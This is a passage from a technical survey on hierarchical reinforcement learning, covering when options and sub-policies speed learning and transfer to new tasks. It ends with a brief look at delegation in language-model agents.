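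Yao and colleagues report better data efficiency and transfer in the office and in *Montezuma's Revenge*. But the designer supplies the list of facts, and the language model's instructions specify which labels it may use. In the four rooms, a list that recorded which room the agent was in would make every doorway crossing a subgoal, because the list changes there. The agent would find the doorways only because the designer had already divided the building into rooms.

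## Why hierarchy speeds up learning on a single task

An agent that discovers its own sub-policies uses experience to do so before they are of any help. If it has only one task to learn, they speed up learning only if they save more experience than they took to discover. The usual argument that they do starts by counting sequences of moves.

### How far the counting argument goes

A flat agent that chooses among four moves at each of 20 steps faces $4^{20}$ possible sequences, or about a trillion. An agent with five options that last five moves each needs only four choices to make 20 moves, so it faces $5^4 = 625$ sequences.

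This assumes that four of the five options, in some order, make up the correct sequence. There are $4^5 = 1{,}024$ possible five-move stretches. If the task requires four different stretches and a designer picks five at random as options, the chance of including all four is about one in nine billion. Averaged over all random sets of five, an attempt with options is about five times less likely to succeed than an attempt with single moves. The saving therefore comes from the knowledge built into the options, not from their length.

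An agent can learn the correct stretches in far fewer attempts if it gets a subgoal reward for each one. Random search would then find each stretch in about 1,024 attempts, so finding all five would take about 5,000, plus about 625 more to find the right order. Simon's safe is easy to open for the same reason, since each dial clicks at its correct setting. Without subgoal rewards, the agent can't tell a useful stretch from a useless one until it has completed the whole task.

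The count also exaggerates how hard the task is for a flat agent, because many sequences lead to the same place. On an open grid, the trillion sequences of 20 moves end in only 441 cells. An agent that learns values stores one number for each action in each cell, and it doesn't need to try every route to a cell to learn what to do there. With systematic exploration, the experience a flat agent needs grows polynomially with the number of states and actions, not exponentially with the length of the task.

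The counting argument therefore fits best when the agent moves at random and almost every wrong move ruins the attempt, as with a combination lock. *Provable Hierarchy-Based Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a family of tasks like this. A learner without the hierarchy loses reward at least in proportion to $2^{W/2}$, where $W$ is the number of steps that the hierarchy turns into a single decision. When $W$ is 20, this factor is about 1,000. But the paper also gives examples of tasks that seem to fit a hierarchy, yet a learner that relies on it still loses a large share of the reward.

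### A guarantee for tasks with repeated parts

Theorists measure learning speed in two ways. Sample complexity is the amount of experience an agent needs before its policy performs within a chosen margin of the best one. Regret is the total reward the agent loses while learning, compared with following the best policy from the start.

*PAC-inspired Option Discovery in Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (Brunskill and Li, 2014) gave the first formal analysis of sample complexity with options. *An Option-Dependent Analysis of Regret Minimization Algorithms in Finite-Horizon Semi-Markov Decision Processes* (2023) relates the difficulty of learning to the number of decisions the agent makes. If pre-trained options last ten steps on average, the agent makes a tenth as many decisions in the same time, and the problem becomes correspondingly easier.

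The clearest guarantee comes from Wen, Precup and colleagues (2020), in *On Efficiency in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*. They divide the states into parts, such as the rooms of a building, and call two parts equivalent if moves and rewards work the same way in both. If the agent plans optimally, its regret after $T$ episodes is at most about

$$H^{3/2}\, M\sqrt{K}\,\sqrt{|A|\,T}$$

ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The symbols are:

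- $H$ is a limit on the expected number of steps in an episode.
- $|A|$ is the number of primitive actions.
- $M$ is the largest number of states in any part, including the states just outside its exits.
- $K$ is the number of different kinds of part.

For an agent that doesn't know about the parts, the corresponding bound has $|S|$, the total number of states, in place of $M\sqrt{K}$.

Suppose a building has 2,500 cells in 100 rooms. Each room has at most 30 cells, counting those just outside its doors, and there are four kinds of room. Then $M\sqrt{K}$ is 60, which replaces 2,500 in the bound and makes it about 42 times lower. Average regret per episode falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, so the agent needs about 1,700 times fewer episodes for the same guarantee. If all 100 rooms were different, $M\sqrt{K}$ would be 300 and the bound only about eight times lower. The agent would still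 have fewer possible outcomes to estimate, because it would know that a move cannot take it to a distant room.

Hierarchy improves the bound most when the parts are small and often repeat, so that $MK$ is much smaller than $|S|$. The agent must also know from the start where the parts are and which ones are equivalent. Wen and colleagues show that planning can also be much faster if the parts have few exits, because the agent can solve each kind of part once and join the solutions together.

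However, the algorithm behind this regret bound doesn't need sub-policies. Before each episode, it samples a plausible model of the building, then plans and follows a policy for the whole model. Jonsson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Best Policy Identification*, point out that the algorithm does not learn a hierarchical policy. Its advantage comes from applying what it learns in one room to every room of the same kind, which a flat agent with the same information could also do.

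### When options are too long

Fruit and Lazaric (2017), in *Exploration-Exploitation in MDPs with Options*, studied a fixed set of options and asked when they reduce regret. They assumed that the options still allow the best policy, that there are no more options than primitive actions, and that every option has a maximum duration. The regret bound with options, divided by the bound with single moves, is then at most about

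$$\frac{D_O\sqrt{|S|} + L}{D\sqrt{|S|}}\;\sqrt{\frac{n}{N}}$$

Here $D$ is the expected number of steps on the best route between the two states that are hardest to connect. $D_O$ is the same quantity when the agent can use only its options, $L$ is the longest duration of an option, and $n$ is the number of options the agent chooses in $N$ steps. A result below 1 favours the options. Longer options reduce $n$, which helps, but they may make some states harder to reach, which raises $D_O$.

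Fruit and Lazaric's example is an open square grid with four options, one for each direction. Each option moves the agent a number of steps drawn uniformly from 1 to $m$. On a 100 by 100 grid, their formula gives a bound about 36% lower than the flat agent's when $m$ is 7, but about 45% higher when $m$ is 30. In their simulations, too, regret first fell as the options got longer, then rose above that of the flat agent. Both agents have four choices in every cell, so the gain comes from a change in how the agent explores, not from having fewer values to learn.

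A small change to the stopping rule, making every option move exactly $m$ steps, removes the benefit. The agent can still reach the target as quickly as before but may be unable to reach the cell next to it without first returning to a random starting point. $D_O$ can then be $1 + m^2$ times as large as $D$, and no value of $m$ meets Fruit and Lazaric's condition for lower regret.

Their guarantee also fails for options that can return to the same state before they end. The doorway options in the four rooms can do this after a slip, so they have no maximum duration. For such options, the bound eventually becomes worse than the flat one. Fruit and Lazaric left open whether this is a real weakness of options or only of their proof.

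In tasks with rare rewards and no randomness, skills help less when the solutions are harder to compress, according to theory and experiments in *When Do Skills Help Reinforcement Learning?* (Li, Poesia and Solar-Lezama, 2024). For example, a few skills can describe many routes through a building with repeated corridors, but not a collection of routes with nothing in common.

### Learning both levels at once

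These guarantees mostly assume that the options or the division into parts are given. Jonsson and colleagues analysed an agent that knows the division but learns the high-level policy and the sub-policies at the same time. In their main example, the parts are rooms with the same layout, and each sub-policy tries to reach a particular exit or the goal.

For goal-reaching tasks with rare rewards, the upper bound on the number of episodes is lower for a hierarchical agent than for a flat one by a factor equal to the number of rooms. If the agent can collect rewards throughout the task, the hierarchical bound is lower only when the number of rooms exceeds the square of the sub-policies' length, which is more than 100 rooms for ten-step sub-policies. Even then, the hierarchical agent converges to the best policy its hierarchy allows, which may be worse than the best flat policy.

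The proof also requires any sub-policy that is nearly optimal for its subgoal to end in nearly the same places as the optimal one. Suppose a sub-policy earns 1 for leaving by the east door and 0.99 for leaving by the south door. If it learns to use the south door, it is nearly optimal for its subgoal, but the high-level policy will be based on the wrong exit. In every known example that meets the requirement, each optimal sub-policy always ends in a single state. Jonsson and colleagues therefore suggest that learning with a hierarchy may be efficient only when sub-policies have clear goals of this kind.

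The hierarchical algorithm was tested in buildings with 4 to 324 identical rooms of nine cells each. The number of episodes it needed grew with the square root of the number of rooms, while the flat algorithm became too slow to run at 121 rooms. In the smallest buildings, the hierarchical algorithm found a good policy sooner but took longer to confirm that it was good enough. Each result came from three runs. The flat algorithm had no information that the rooms were identical, so these tests don't separate the benefit of sub-policies from the benefit of sharing experience between rooms.

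### Experience replay as a rival explanation

In *The Utility of Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, Jong, Hester and Stone (2008) investigated why options had improved learning in earlier grid-world experiments. They identified better exploration as a key benefit, but getting it required specially designed options and a lot of prior knowledge of the task. Options that fit a task badly can make exploration much worse.

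Most of the other benefits came from experience replay, in which an agent stores its past moves and learns from them repeatedly. A flat agent with experience replay did just as well. In the twelve-step corridor, for example, replaying one successful trip in reverse carries the goal's value back to the start, so the agent doesn't need options for that.

Experience replay later became a standard part of reinforcement learning, so Jong and colleagues' result could not explain why hierarchical agents still did better on harder tasks. By 2018, HIRO and similar methods were solving robot tasks on which flat agents made almost no progress.

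### Four explanations tested on simulated robots

Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, set out to explain this gap. They used four tasks with the ant, the simulated robot from the HIRO experiments:

- In AntMaze, the ant walks to the end of a U-shaped corridor.
- In AntPush, it has to push a large block aside to reach its target.
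- In AntBlock, it pushes a small block to a target position.
- In AntBlockMaze, it does the same in a maze.

One experiment compared flat agents with three hierarchical ones: standard HIRO, HIRO with hindsight relabelling, and an agent with options. Each agent had 10 million steps of experience, and the results were averaged over five runs. The flat agents used the same learning algorithm and network settings as HIRO. The hierarchical agents performed well, while the flat ones hardly improved.

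Nachum and colleagues then tested four common explanations for the difference.

| Explanation | Proposed benefit of hierarchy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training over longer periods | Reward information travels back several steps at once | Helps, but a flat agent can get the same benefit |
| Exploring over longer periods | The agent keeps to one course instead of constantly changing direction | Helps, even in flat agents |
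| Training with meaningful choices | The agent learns the value of target positions instead of joint forces | Negligible effect |
| Exploring with meaningful choices | The agent tries random target positions instead of random joint forces | Helps, even in flat agents |

HIRO normally uses ten-step periods for both training and exploration, so the first experiment varied the length of one while keeping the other fixed. In AntMaze and AntPush, training over more than one step was essential, but longer periods were not clearly better. For exploration, longer periods tended to help in every task except AntMaze. HIRO often made some progress even when it chose a new target position at every step, so the length of the periods could not explain the whole gap.

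A flat agent can also learn from several steps at once by using multi-step rewards. With a period of three steps, it moves its value estimate for an action towards

$$r_{t+1} + r_{t+2} + r_{t+3} + \gamma\, Q\big(s_{t+3}, \pi(s_{t+3})\big)$$

where $\pi(s_{t+3})$ is the action its policy would choose three steps later. Value then travels back three steps per update, although the agent still chooses a primitive action at every step.

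To test whether this was enough, Nachum and colleagues trained a flat "shadow" agent alongside HIRO. The shadow agent took 70% of its training data from its own experience and 30% from HIRO's, so it could learn from HIRO's exploration but still had to learn which joint forces to use. With three-step rewards, it did about as well as HIRO in every task except AntMaze, where it did slightly worse. Flat agents that used multi-step rewards without HIRO's experience still failed.

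The experiment is strong evidence that the high-level policy was not needed to learn from good data on these tasks. But the shadow agent depended on a hierarchical agent to collect some of that data.

### Flat agents that explore like hierarchical ones

Nachum and colleagues therefore designed two exploration methods that don't use a high-level policy. Explore & Exploit trains two flat policies. One maximises the task reward, and the other learns to reach random target positions that drift over time. At regular intervals, the agent picks one to control the ant, choosing the reward-seeking policy 80% of the time. Both policies learn from all of the ant's experience.

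Switching Ensemble trains five flat policies, all on the task reward. At regular intervals, the agent chooses one at random. The policies differ because they start with different random settings, so switching between them produces varied behaviour without any target positions.

Explore & Exploit and Switching Ensemble both used three-step rewards and the same amount of experience as the hierarchical agents. Each performed about as well as those agents on three of the four tasks, but Explore & Exploit did worse on AntBlockMaze and Switching Ensemble did worse on AntPush. Keeping the same policy for several steps was almost always better than switching at every step.

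These results make better exploration the most likely reason for HIRO's success on these tasks. They also weaken the case for a learned high-level policy, since random switching worked nearly as well. But neither flat method matched the hierarchical agents on every task, and a designer might not know in advance which flat method would suit a new one.

Explore & Exploit also keeps several parts of a hierarchical agent. It has a goal-conditioned policy with its own subgoal reward and follows that policy for many steps at a time. The main part it lacks is a high-level policy that learns which targets are useful.

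Nachum and colleagues also found that using separate neural networks for different policies improved performance. When they combined HIRO's two levels into one network with two outputs, performance fell. The same happened with the two flat methods, and HIRO and Explore & Exploit were especially sensitive to the change. This supports dividing an agent into modules, but the modules do not have to form a hierarchy.

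The study has several limits. Nachum and colleagues specified subgoals as the ant's horizontal position, which suits tasks about moving around. Explore & Exploit also used positions, so both it and HIRO benefited from a designer's knowledge of what mattered in these tasks. The study covered only two-level agents with fixed periods, and the researchers note that tasks with rarer rewards may need other forms of exploration. They didn't test whether hierarchy helps with transfer. They also note that theoretical results such as Brunskill and Li's assume nearly optimal options, which agents rarely have in practice.

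### Later evidence on exploration and credit assignment

*On Credit Assignment in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2022) challenges the conclusion that exploration explains most of the benefit. It compares how flat and hierarchical agents pass reward information back to earlier decisions, and introduces the Hierarchical $Q(\lambda)$ algorithm. In tests designed to remove any benefit from exploration, generalisation or transfer, the hierarchical agent still did better than flat agents. Nachum and colleagues also found that passing reward back over several steps was important, but in their tasks a flat agent with multi-step rewards gained nearly all of that benefit. Together, the results suggest that hierarchy can improve credit assignment, though how much depends on the flat method it is compared with.

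Experiments by Liu and Jing support the view that committing to a sub-policy, or option, is most useful for exploration. Agents that switched options freely from the start learned poorly. Another group finished each option before choosing again for the first 500 episodes, then kept the options fixed while the high-level policy learned to choose at every step. With eight options and a moderate chance of slipping, these two-stage agents later needed an average of 18.0 steps to reach the goal. Agents trained to finish their options throughout needed 23.4, although both groups could choose at every step during the test. The two-stage agents had the lower average in all twelve settings, but some differences were small compared with the variation between agents. All of these agents were hierarchical, so the comparison shows when commitment helps but not whether a flat agent with better exploration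 could do as well.

Hierarchy appears to help more when rewards are rarer. Director succeeded in mazes where the agent gets no reward for moving closer to the target, which suggests that the flat methods of Nachum and colleagues may not be enough for such tasks. However, Director's exploration bonus may explain part of its success.

The test of Wayfarer with and without its options is a closer comparison. Wayfarer learned the options while playing, so the experience it used to learn them counted towards its total. The options still helped, though more in some games than in others.

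Klissarov and colleagues compare deciding whether to use hierarchy to choosing a programming language. A programmer with plenty of time and only one program to write might get the fastest program by using assembly language, which gives precise control over the machine. Most programmers use higher-level languages because they can write programs faster and reuse the parts, even if the programs run more slowly. Hierarchical agents often similarly give up some final performance to learn from less experience. An agent with a single task can only make up for the effort of discovering its sub-policies on that task.

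## Whether learned sub-policies transfer to new tasks

Discovering sub-policies takes experience and computation, which are easier to justify when an agent can use the sub-policies on many related tasks. According to the survey by Klissarov and colleagues, the value of a learned hierarchy depends on how well it suits the tasks and on whether the agent uses it for long enough to make up for the effort of finding it.

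### How many tasks repay the cost of discovery

Suppose discovery takes $D$ steps of experience. A new task then takes $H$ steps to learn with the sub-policies and $F$ steps from scratch. Over $n$ tasks the hierarchical agent uses $D + nH$ steps and the flat agent uses $nF$, so discovery pays off when

$$n > \frac{D}{F - H}$$

In a hypothetical example, discovering the sub-policies takes 5 million steps, and using them reduces the steps needed for each task from 1 million to 200,000. Each task then takes 800,000 fewer steps, so the total saved exceeds the steps used for discovery on the seventh task.

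This assumes that the sub-policies suit every task. Suppose they suit only half the tasks and mislead the agent on the rest, so that learning each of those takes 1.2 million steps instead of 1 million. The average saving falls to 300,000 steps per task, and the agent breaks even on the seventeenth task. If the sub-policies suit only one task in five, the gains and losses cancel and the agent never breaks even. Researchers call it negative transfer when earlier learning makes a new task harder to learn than it would be from scratch.

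The formula also holds only if the flat agent starts every task untrained. But a flat agent could train on earlier tasks for the same 5 million steps. If it then needed 300,000 steps for each new task, the hierarchy would save only 100,000 steps per task. A fair test of hierarchy therefore gives the flat agent the same earlier training, data and information about the goal, which few experiments on transfer do.

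*Convergence and stability of Q-learning in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a hierarchical agent already trained on one goal learned a second in about 6,816 episodes, while an untrained hierarchical agent took about 8,620. Earlier training therefore saved about 1,804 episodes, or 21%. If that training had also taken 8,620 episodes and had no other use, the agent would need to learn five later goals with the same saving to make up for it. Because both agents were hierarchical, the comparison shows the benefit of earlier training but not of hierarchy.

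Recordings and pretrained language models can cover some of the cost, as Klissarov and colleagues point out.

### Four premises of the argument for transfer

The argument for transfer relies on four assumptions: tasks share parts, the agent finds those parts, the parts still work in new settings, and a high-level policy can easily recombine them.

A four-legged robot that can walk north, south, east and west has all the skills it needs for any maze, as Abbasfar, Azimmohseni and Rohban (2026) point out in *Learning Transferable Skills using Goal-Conditioned Bisimulation*. Other tasks have less in common. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* warns that two tasks are unlikely to share all their subtasks, and that when they don't, transfer supplies only part of a policy and the agent has to learn the rest.

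Sub-policies that transfer are hard to find, because those that work well together on one task may be useless on the next. *Meta Learning Shared Hierarchies* (Frans, Ho and colleagues, 2017) addresses this problem with a training procedure in which the agent keeps its sub-policies from task to task but starts each task with an untrained high-level policy. On each task, the agent first trains only the high-level policy, then trains both levels for a short time. The sub-policies therefore have to be useful to a high-level policy that has only just learned the task.

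In a simple test, the agent saw two points and got a reward for being near one of them, without knowing which. It learned a separate sub-policy for going to each point, so in a new task it only had to find out which one to use. When Frans and colleagues left out the stage that trains the high-level policy alone, both sub-policies at first headed for the same point.

They also trained agents on many goals in the four rooms and then gave them a new goal. Their agent reached a high reward sooner than a flat agent that started from scratch. Option-Critic did about as well as its own flat baseline, so its earlier training seems not to have helped.

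The third premise fails when a sub-policy depends on details that change. A policy that has learned "in cell 14, go right" is useless in another building, but one that has learned "go to the door you can see" may still work. In 2007, George Konidaris and Andrew Barto proposed portable options, which choose actions based on what the agent senses around it rather than its position on a particular map. Klissarov and colleagues cite this work to support the idea that options with suitable representations can remain useful in similar but unfamiliar conditions.

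Learned sub-policies can still fail to transfer. *Exploiting Local Dynamics Regularity for Reusable Skills in Offline Hierarchical RL* (Daval, Peri and colleagues, 2026) tested HIQL, a hierarchical method that learns both levels from recorded behaviour, in five grid rooms that differed only in their coordinates. After training in one room, HIQL failed in the others, even though the same moves would have worked.

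Their remedy is to describe a start and a goal by the moves that connect them. For a start $s$ and goal $g$, joined in the recordings by the action sequence $\mathbf{a}$, two encoders $\phi$ and $\psi$ learn to minimise

$$-\log \frac{\exp\big(\phi(s,g)\cdot\psi(\mathbf{a})/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(\phi(s,g)\cdot\psi(\mathbf{a}_j)/\tau\big)}$$

The sum runs over all the action sequences in a batch of recordings, and $\tau$ is a constant that controls how much small differences in score affect the loss. The loss is low when the code for a start and goal matches its own action sequence better than it matches the others, so "three cells to the right" gets a similar code in every room.

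With this encoder, HIQL solved all the unfamiliar rooms. But the encoder had trained on data from all five rooms, so only the policy was trained without the unfamiliar ones. In a test with 20 rooms, agents trained on four. HIQL with the encoder solved 12 of the other 16, and plain HIQL solved eight.

The last premise, that sub-policies are easy to recombine, depends on the high-level policy's shorter horizon. Frans and colleagues took sub-policies that a simulated ant had learned while walking to nearby targets and reused them in an obstacle course with a chasing enemy and a reward only at the far corner. Each attempt lasted 2,000 steps, but the high-level policy chose a sub-policy every 200 steps, so it made ten decisions. The hierarchical agent's average reward was 193, compared with 0 for a flat agent that started from scratch. Reuse clearly made the reward reachable, but because the flat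 agent had no earlier training, we can't tell whether the reused behaviour had to be in separate sub-policies.

### New orders and longer chains

The easiest kind of transfer should be using known skills in a new order. Sohn, Oh and Lee (2018), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Zero-shot Generalization with Subtask Dependencies*, tested this in grid worlds where some subtasks unlock others. In a mining game, for example, the agent needs firewood or coal before it can light a furnace. The agent receives a graph that shows each subtask's reward and prerequisites. It already has sub-policies for the subtasks, so it only has to learn which subtask to do next in the limited time available.

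In a second game, with randomly generated graphs and some moving objects, the agent trained on 500 graphs. The researchers then tested it on 2,000 new ones without further training. They scored each agent's reward $R$ as

$$\bar{R} = \frac{R - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{best}} - R_{\text{random}}}$$

so choosing subtasks at random scores 0 and the best plan found by exhaustive search scores 1. The training graphs had four layers of subtasks.

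| New graphs in the test | Learned high-level policy | Fixed rule that uses the graph | Always taking the largest immediate reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers, 13 subtasks | 0.820 | 0.721 | 0.164 |
| 4 layers, 15 subtasks | 0.785 | 0.682 | 0.144 |
| 5 layers, 16 subtasks | 0.715 | 0.623 | 0.178 |
| 6 layers, 16 subtasks | 0.527 | 0.424 | 0.228 |

The first row shows the test of new orders, since its graphs have the same shape as those in training. The learned policy chose about as well as a planner that ran 32,000 simulations. But the fixed rule, which gives each subtask credit for the later rewards it helps to unlock, did nearly as well without any learning. Most of the success therefore comes from having the graph, which the designer supplied.

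Sohn and colleagues also trained separate agents directly on the test graphs. These agents scored only 0.346 on the graphs in the first row, but they had less information because they could not see the graph. None of the agents in the comparison chose primitive actions.

The other rows cover longer chains. The score falls from 0.785 to 0.527 as the graphs grow from four layers to six, although the number of subtasks hardly changes. The number of steps that must happen in sequence seems to hurt the score more than the number of skills to choose from.

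Frans and colleagues made a fairer comparison with flat agents. They trained a simulated humanoid on two separate tasks, walking forwards upright and moving backwards under a low obstacle. In the test, it had to walk forwards, turn around and crawl backwards under the obstacle in one attempt. The hierarchical agent earned a reward of 14,333. A flat policy that had trained on the same two tasks earned 6,055, and a flat policy that started from scratch earned −643.

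Earlier training therefore helped the flat agent a lot, and hierarchy added another large gain. This is some of the best evidence that sub-policies themselves help with transfer. Still, the flat agent had one policy for two tasks that require opposite behaviour. A goal-conditioned flat policy could have kept the two behaviours separate and would have been a stronger baseline.

### Recombining skills in NetHack

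The longest chains of skills come from tests of MaestroMotif in the game *NetHack*. MaestroMotif uses a language model to train skills and combine them for new tasks. Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues (2024) gave it five skills: exploring a level, going down, going up, trading with shopkeepers and checking items at altars.

The table gives success rates for reaching three places in the game. The flat agents trained separately on each task, which took several days of processor time per task.

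| Place to reach | MaestroMotif, no further training | Flat agent, rewards from a language model | Flat agent, task reward plus game score | Language model choosing every move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gnomish Mines | 46% | 9% | 3.2% | 0.1% |
| Delphi | 29% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Minetown | 7.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Three further tasks combined several goals. In one, the agent had to find the Gnomish Mines, eat there after becoming hungry, and only then travel to Delphi. MaestroMotif succeeded in 7.9% of attempts at this task, and in 24.8% and 7.1% of attempts at the other two. A language model that chose every move never completed any of the three tasks, nor did flat agents trained on each task with rewards based on its description.

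The gap is large, even though the flat agents had the advantage of practice on the task itself. But they lacked the designers' division of the game into five skills and the rules for when each skill should start and stop. The experiment shows that a good division, once someone has supplied it, can serve many tasks, though it leaves open how a flat agent would do with the same knowledge.

Most of the skills improved little when the agent practised each one in separate episodes. When it switched between skills within an episode, it learned the simple ones first and used them to reach places, such as a shop, where it could practise the harder ones. Larger language models wrote better programs for combining the skills.

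*Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026), also about language agents and NetHack, notes a similar gap in earlier research. Some studies of agents that call pieces of code as skills did not measure how much those skills improve on primitive actions.

### Skills that share parts of their descriptions

If an agent identifies each skill only by a number, it can't use what it knows about skills 1 to 20 to work out skill 21. A compositional representation describes each skill using parts shared with other skills. An agent that can push a red ball behind a green cube and a blue ball in front of the cube might then be able to push a red ball in front of the cube without practice.

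In *Language as an Abstraction for Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2019) tested transfer using a simulated table of coloured objects. The low-level policy read an instruction one word at a time and pushed objects until the instruction was satisfied. The agent also learned in hindsight from instructions that happened to describe the result of an attempt.

The comparison agent had the same training but received each instruction as a list of numbers. The whole sentence could be recovered from the list, but the numbers did not correspond to individual words. In the hardest test, every instruction had the word "red" in its first half, where it had never appeared during training. The table shows how many instructions each agent completed in 100 steps.

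| Agent | Training instructions | New instructions with "red" in the first half |
|---|---|---|
| Reads words | 20.09 | 8.13 |
| Receives a non-compositional code | 7.54 | 0.76 |
| Acts at random | 0.11 | 0.18 |

The agent that read words lost about 60% of its performance on the new instructions, and the other agent lost about 90%. When the researchers instead chose the test instructions at random, the word-reading agent did as well on them as in training. It could therefore handle new sentences, but had much more trouble when a familiar word appeared in an unfamiliar position.

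Both agents had the same supervision, so the comparison is good evidence for compositional descriptions. But the second agent also learned much less during training, so its weak test score is only partly a failure to generalise. Both agents were low-level policies following instructions, so the test is better evidence about how to describe skills than about whether to use a hierarchy.

Jiang and colleagues then added a high-level policy that chose an instruction every five steps. They tested this agent on three tasks that required arranging several objects and rewarded only a perfect arrangement. It solved all three, while a flat agent solved two and HIRO and Option-Critic made little progress. The training step count included the steps used to train the low-level policy, which all three tasks shared. However, the flat agent did not learn from descriptions of what it had done.

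When there were few instructions, using a separate code for each worked as well as describing them in words, or better. Word-based descriptions did better only as the number of instructions grew, much as discovering sub-policies helps when there are enough tasks to share them.

An agent can also use a description to recognize that it already has the skill it needs. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, Yao and colleagues' system gave the same label to moving from the right ladder to the middle ladder with and without a key, so the agent could use one sub-policy for both. In their simulated office, an agent that had learned to deliver coffee and mail separately learned the combined task faster than an earlier hierarchical method did. It also broke fewer rules, such as avoiding the plants, than an agent that learned the task from scratch. Yao and colleagues did not include a flat agent for comparison,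 so these results support the labels more than the hierarchy.

### A new layout

In 2022, Eppe and colleagues wrote that transfer to new problems without practice worked only for minor variations of a task or in simple settings such as grid worlds. More recent experiments move simulated robots to mazes with different walls.

Abbasfar and colleagues trained agents on recordings from a single maze. Their method first learns a map $\phi$ that assigns a list of numbers to each state. Each skill is a direction $z$ on this map, and its subgoal reward is the distance it moves the agent in that direction:

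$$r = \big(\phi(s') - \phi(s)\big) \cdot z$$

A sub-policy could earn a lot of this reward by memorising the maze, for example by making a detour that works only with the original walls. To prevent this, the researchers hide most of the state from it. The sub-policy receives only an encoding in which two states look alike if the same actions have the same effects in both. The encoding is based on the distance

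$$d(s_1,s_2) = \mathbb{E}_a\Big[\lVert \Delta_a(s_1) - \Delta_a(s_2) \rVert_1 + \gamma\, d(s_1',s_2')\Big]$$

Here $\Delta_a(s)$ is the change on the map when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $s_1'$ and $s_2'$ are the states that follow. The distance between two open corridors at opposite ends of a maze is small, while a place beside a wall is far from both.

In the first test, the sub-policies stayed fixed and a new high-level policy learned to reach a goal in an unfamiliar maze. It succeeded 83% of the time on average, compared with 52% and 44% for two earlier methods of learning skills, HILP and OPAL. A flat agent succeeded less than 1% of the time, but it had no earlier training. Because its success rate was so close to zero, the comparison with it also could not have detected negative transfer.

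OPAL, which learns skills by imitation, depended heavily on the quality of the recordings. In medium-sized mazes with the ant, it succeeded 99% of the time after training on recordings of purposeful walking, but only 2% of the time after training on recordings of undirected exploration.

The second test is more useful for judging hierarchy, because the flat agents learned from the same single maze. No agent could train in the new maze, but each received a sample of its states and a planner that searched for a route through them. The table shows the average success rate across ten combinations of robot, maze size and recordings, and the rates in two of the medium-sized mazes.

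| Method | Average | Point robot | Ant robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCIQL, flat | 46% | 89% | 6% |
| HIQL, hierarchical | 3% | 0% | 5% |
| Method of Abbasfar and colleagues | 52% | 37% | 76% |

HIQL, which learns two levels, did far worse than the flat method, so learning two levels does not by itself make behaviour transferable. The new method did much better than the flat method with the ant, which has to coordinate its legs, but worse with the point robot. Some of its advantage may come from the planner, which searched the learned map for the new method but raw states for the flat one. The flat policies also relied on some hierarchy, because a planner that supplies a route is a kind of higher level.

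The method seems to need both its map and its restricted input. In the large ant maze, the complete method succeeded in 84% of attempts in new layouts, while variants that replaced the map, the restricted input or both succeeded in at most 45%. HILP, the variant that reached 45%, succeeded in 72% of attempts on new tasks.

### A new body or new dynamics

A sub-policy that outputs joint forces is fitted to one body. If a robot's legs become longer or the floor becomes slippery, the same forces produce a different movement. The methods for transferring skills between rooms and mazes offer little help here, because they identify similar situations by whether the same actions work in both, and a new body needs different actions.

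The high-level policy is more likely to transfer to a new robot than the sub-policies are. "Go through the east door, then the south door" makes sense for any robot that can get through doors, so a new robot could keep this plan and learn only new sub-policies. That works if the new sub-policies reach the same subgoals about as reliably as the old ones. If the first robot had legs and the second has wheels, a plan that uses the stairs will have to change.

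Eppe and colleagues mention research on transfer between robots with different bodies, but there is much less evidence for this than for transfer to new orders or layouts. All the experiments described above used the same body in training and testing. Abbasfar and colleagues, for example, used both a point robot and an ant but did not transfer skills between them. They also assume that an action always has the same result in a given state, and leave environments with random events for later work.

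### When earlier training gets in the way

Researchers can detect negative transfer only by comparing an experienced agent with one that starts fresh, and many studies of transfer leave out that comparison or make the task too hard for the fresh agent. The clearest case involving options is still Jong and colleagues' finding that badly fitting options can make exploration much worse. People can show negative transfer too, as when practice on some subway routes led them to take a longer one.

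The 2025 study of two successive goals tested directly whether training on the first goal would bias the agent towards it. The experienced agent instead learned the second goal faster, and its results varied less during training.

Earlier training can also hurt flat agents. In the test with two points, a flat policy trained on all the tasks together always went to the same point, whichever held the reward, and so missed half the available reward. The separate sub-policies avoided this because each had to learn only one goal.

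A high-level policy can stop calling a sub-policy that doesn't help, but only after trying it several times. On a task the sub-policy doesn't suit, those attempts add to the training needed.

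## Hierarchy in language-model agents

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to an environment, such as a website. On each turn, the model reads a description of the situation, writes some reasoning and ends with an action, such as clicking a link. Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *HiPER* that such an agent may write tens of thousands of tokens before it gets any useful feedback. It therefore has the same difficulties with exploration and credit assignment as a robot in a maze.

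Researchers call three different arrangements hierarchical:

- **Delegation:** software lets one model divide a task and pass the parts to other models, or to copies of itself.
- **Written subgoals:** a single model states a subgoal in words, keeps it for several turns and chooses actions that serve it.
- **Internal sub-policies:** patterns of activity inside a network steer its behaviour for many steps, without any subgoal appearing in the text.

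Any of these counts as hierarchical reinforcement learning only when rewards train the agent's choice of sub-policies or subgoals, the sub-policies themselves, or both. Delegating or writing subgoals doesn't qualify by itself, because developers can get a model to do either simply by instructing it to.

### Delegation among models and robots

Anthropic's *How We Built Our Multi-Agent Research System* (2025) describes a lead model that plans a search and gives separate questions to several subagents, which search at the same time and report back. Anthropic improved the division of work mainly by rewriting the instructions, for example by having the lead model give each subagent a clear objective. The lead model's requests resemble calls to options, but Anthropic shaped them more through written instructions than through rewards.

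Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2.5 (2026) to delegate, which is a form of hierarchical reinforcement learning. The coordinating model, which splits up the task, is a high-level policy trained with rewards, and the subagents are fixed sub-policies. The coordinator tended to do all the work itself, so early in training Moonshot gave it an extra reward for running subagents in parallel.

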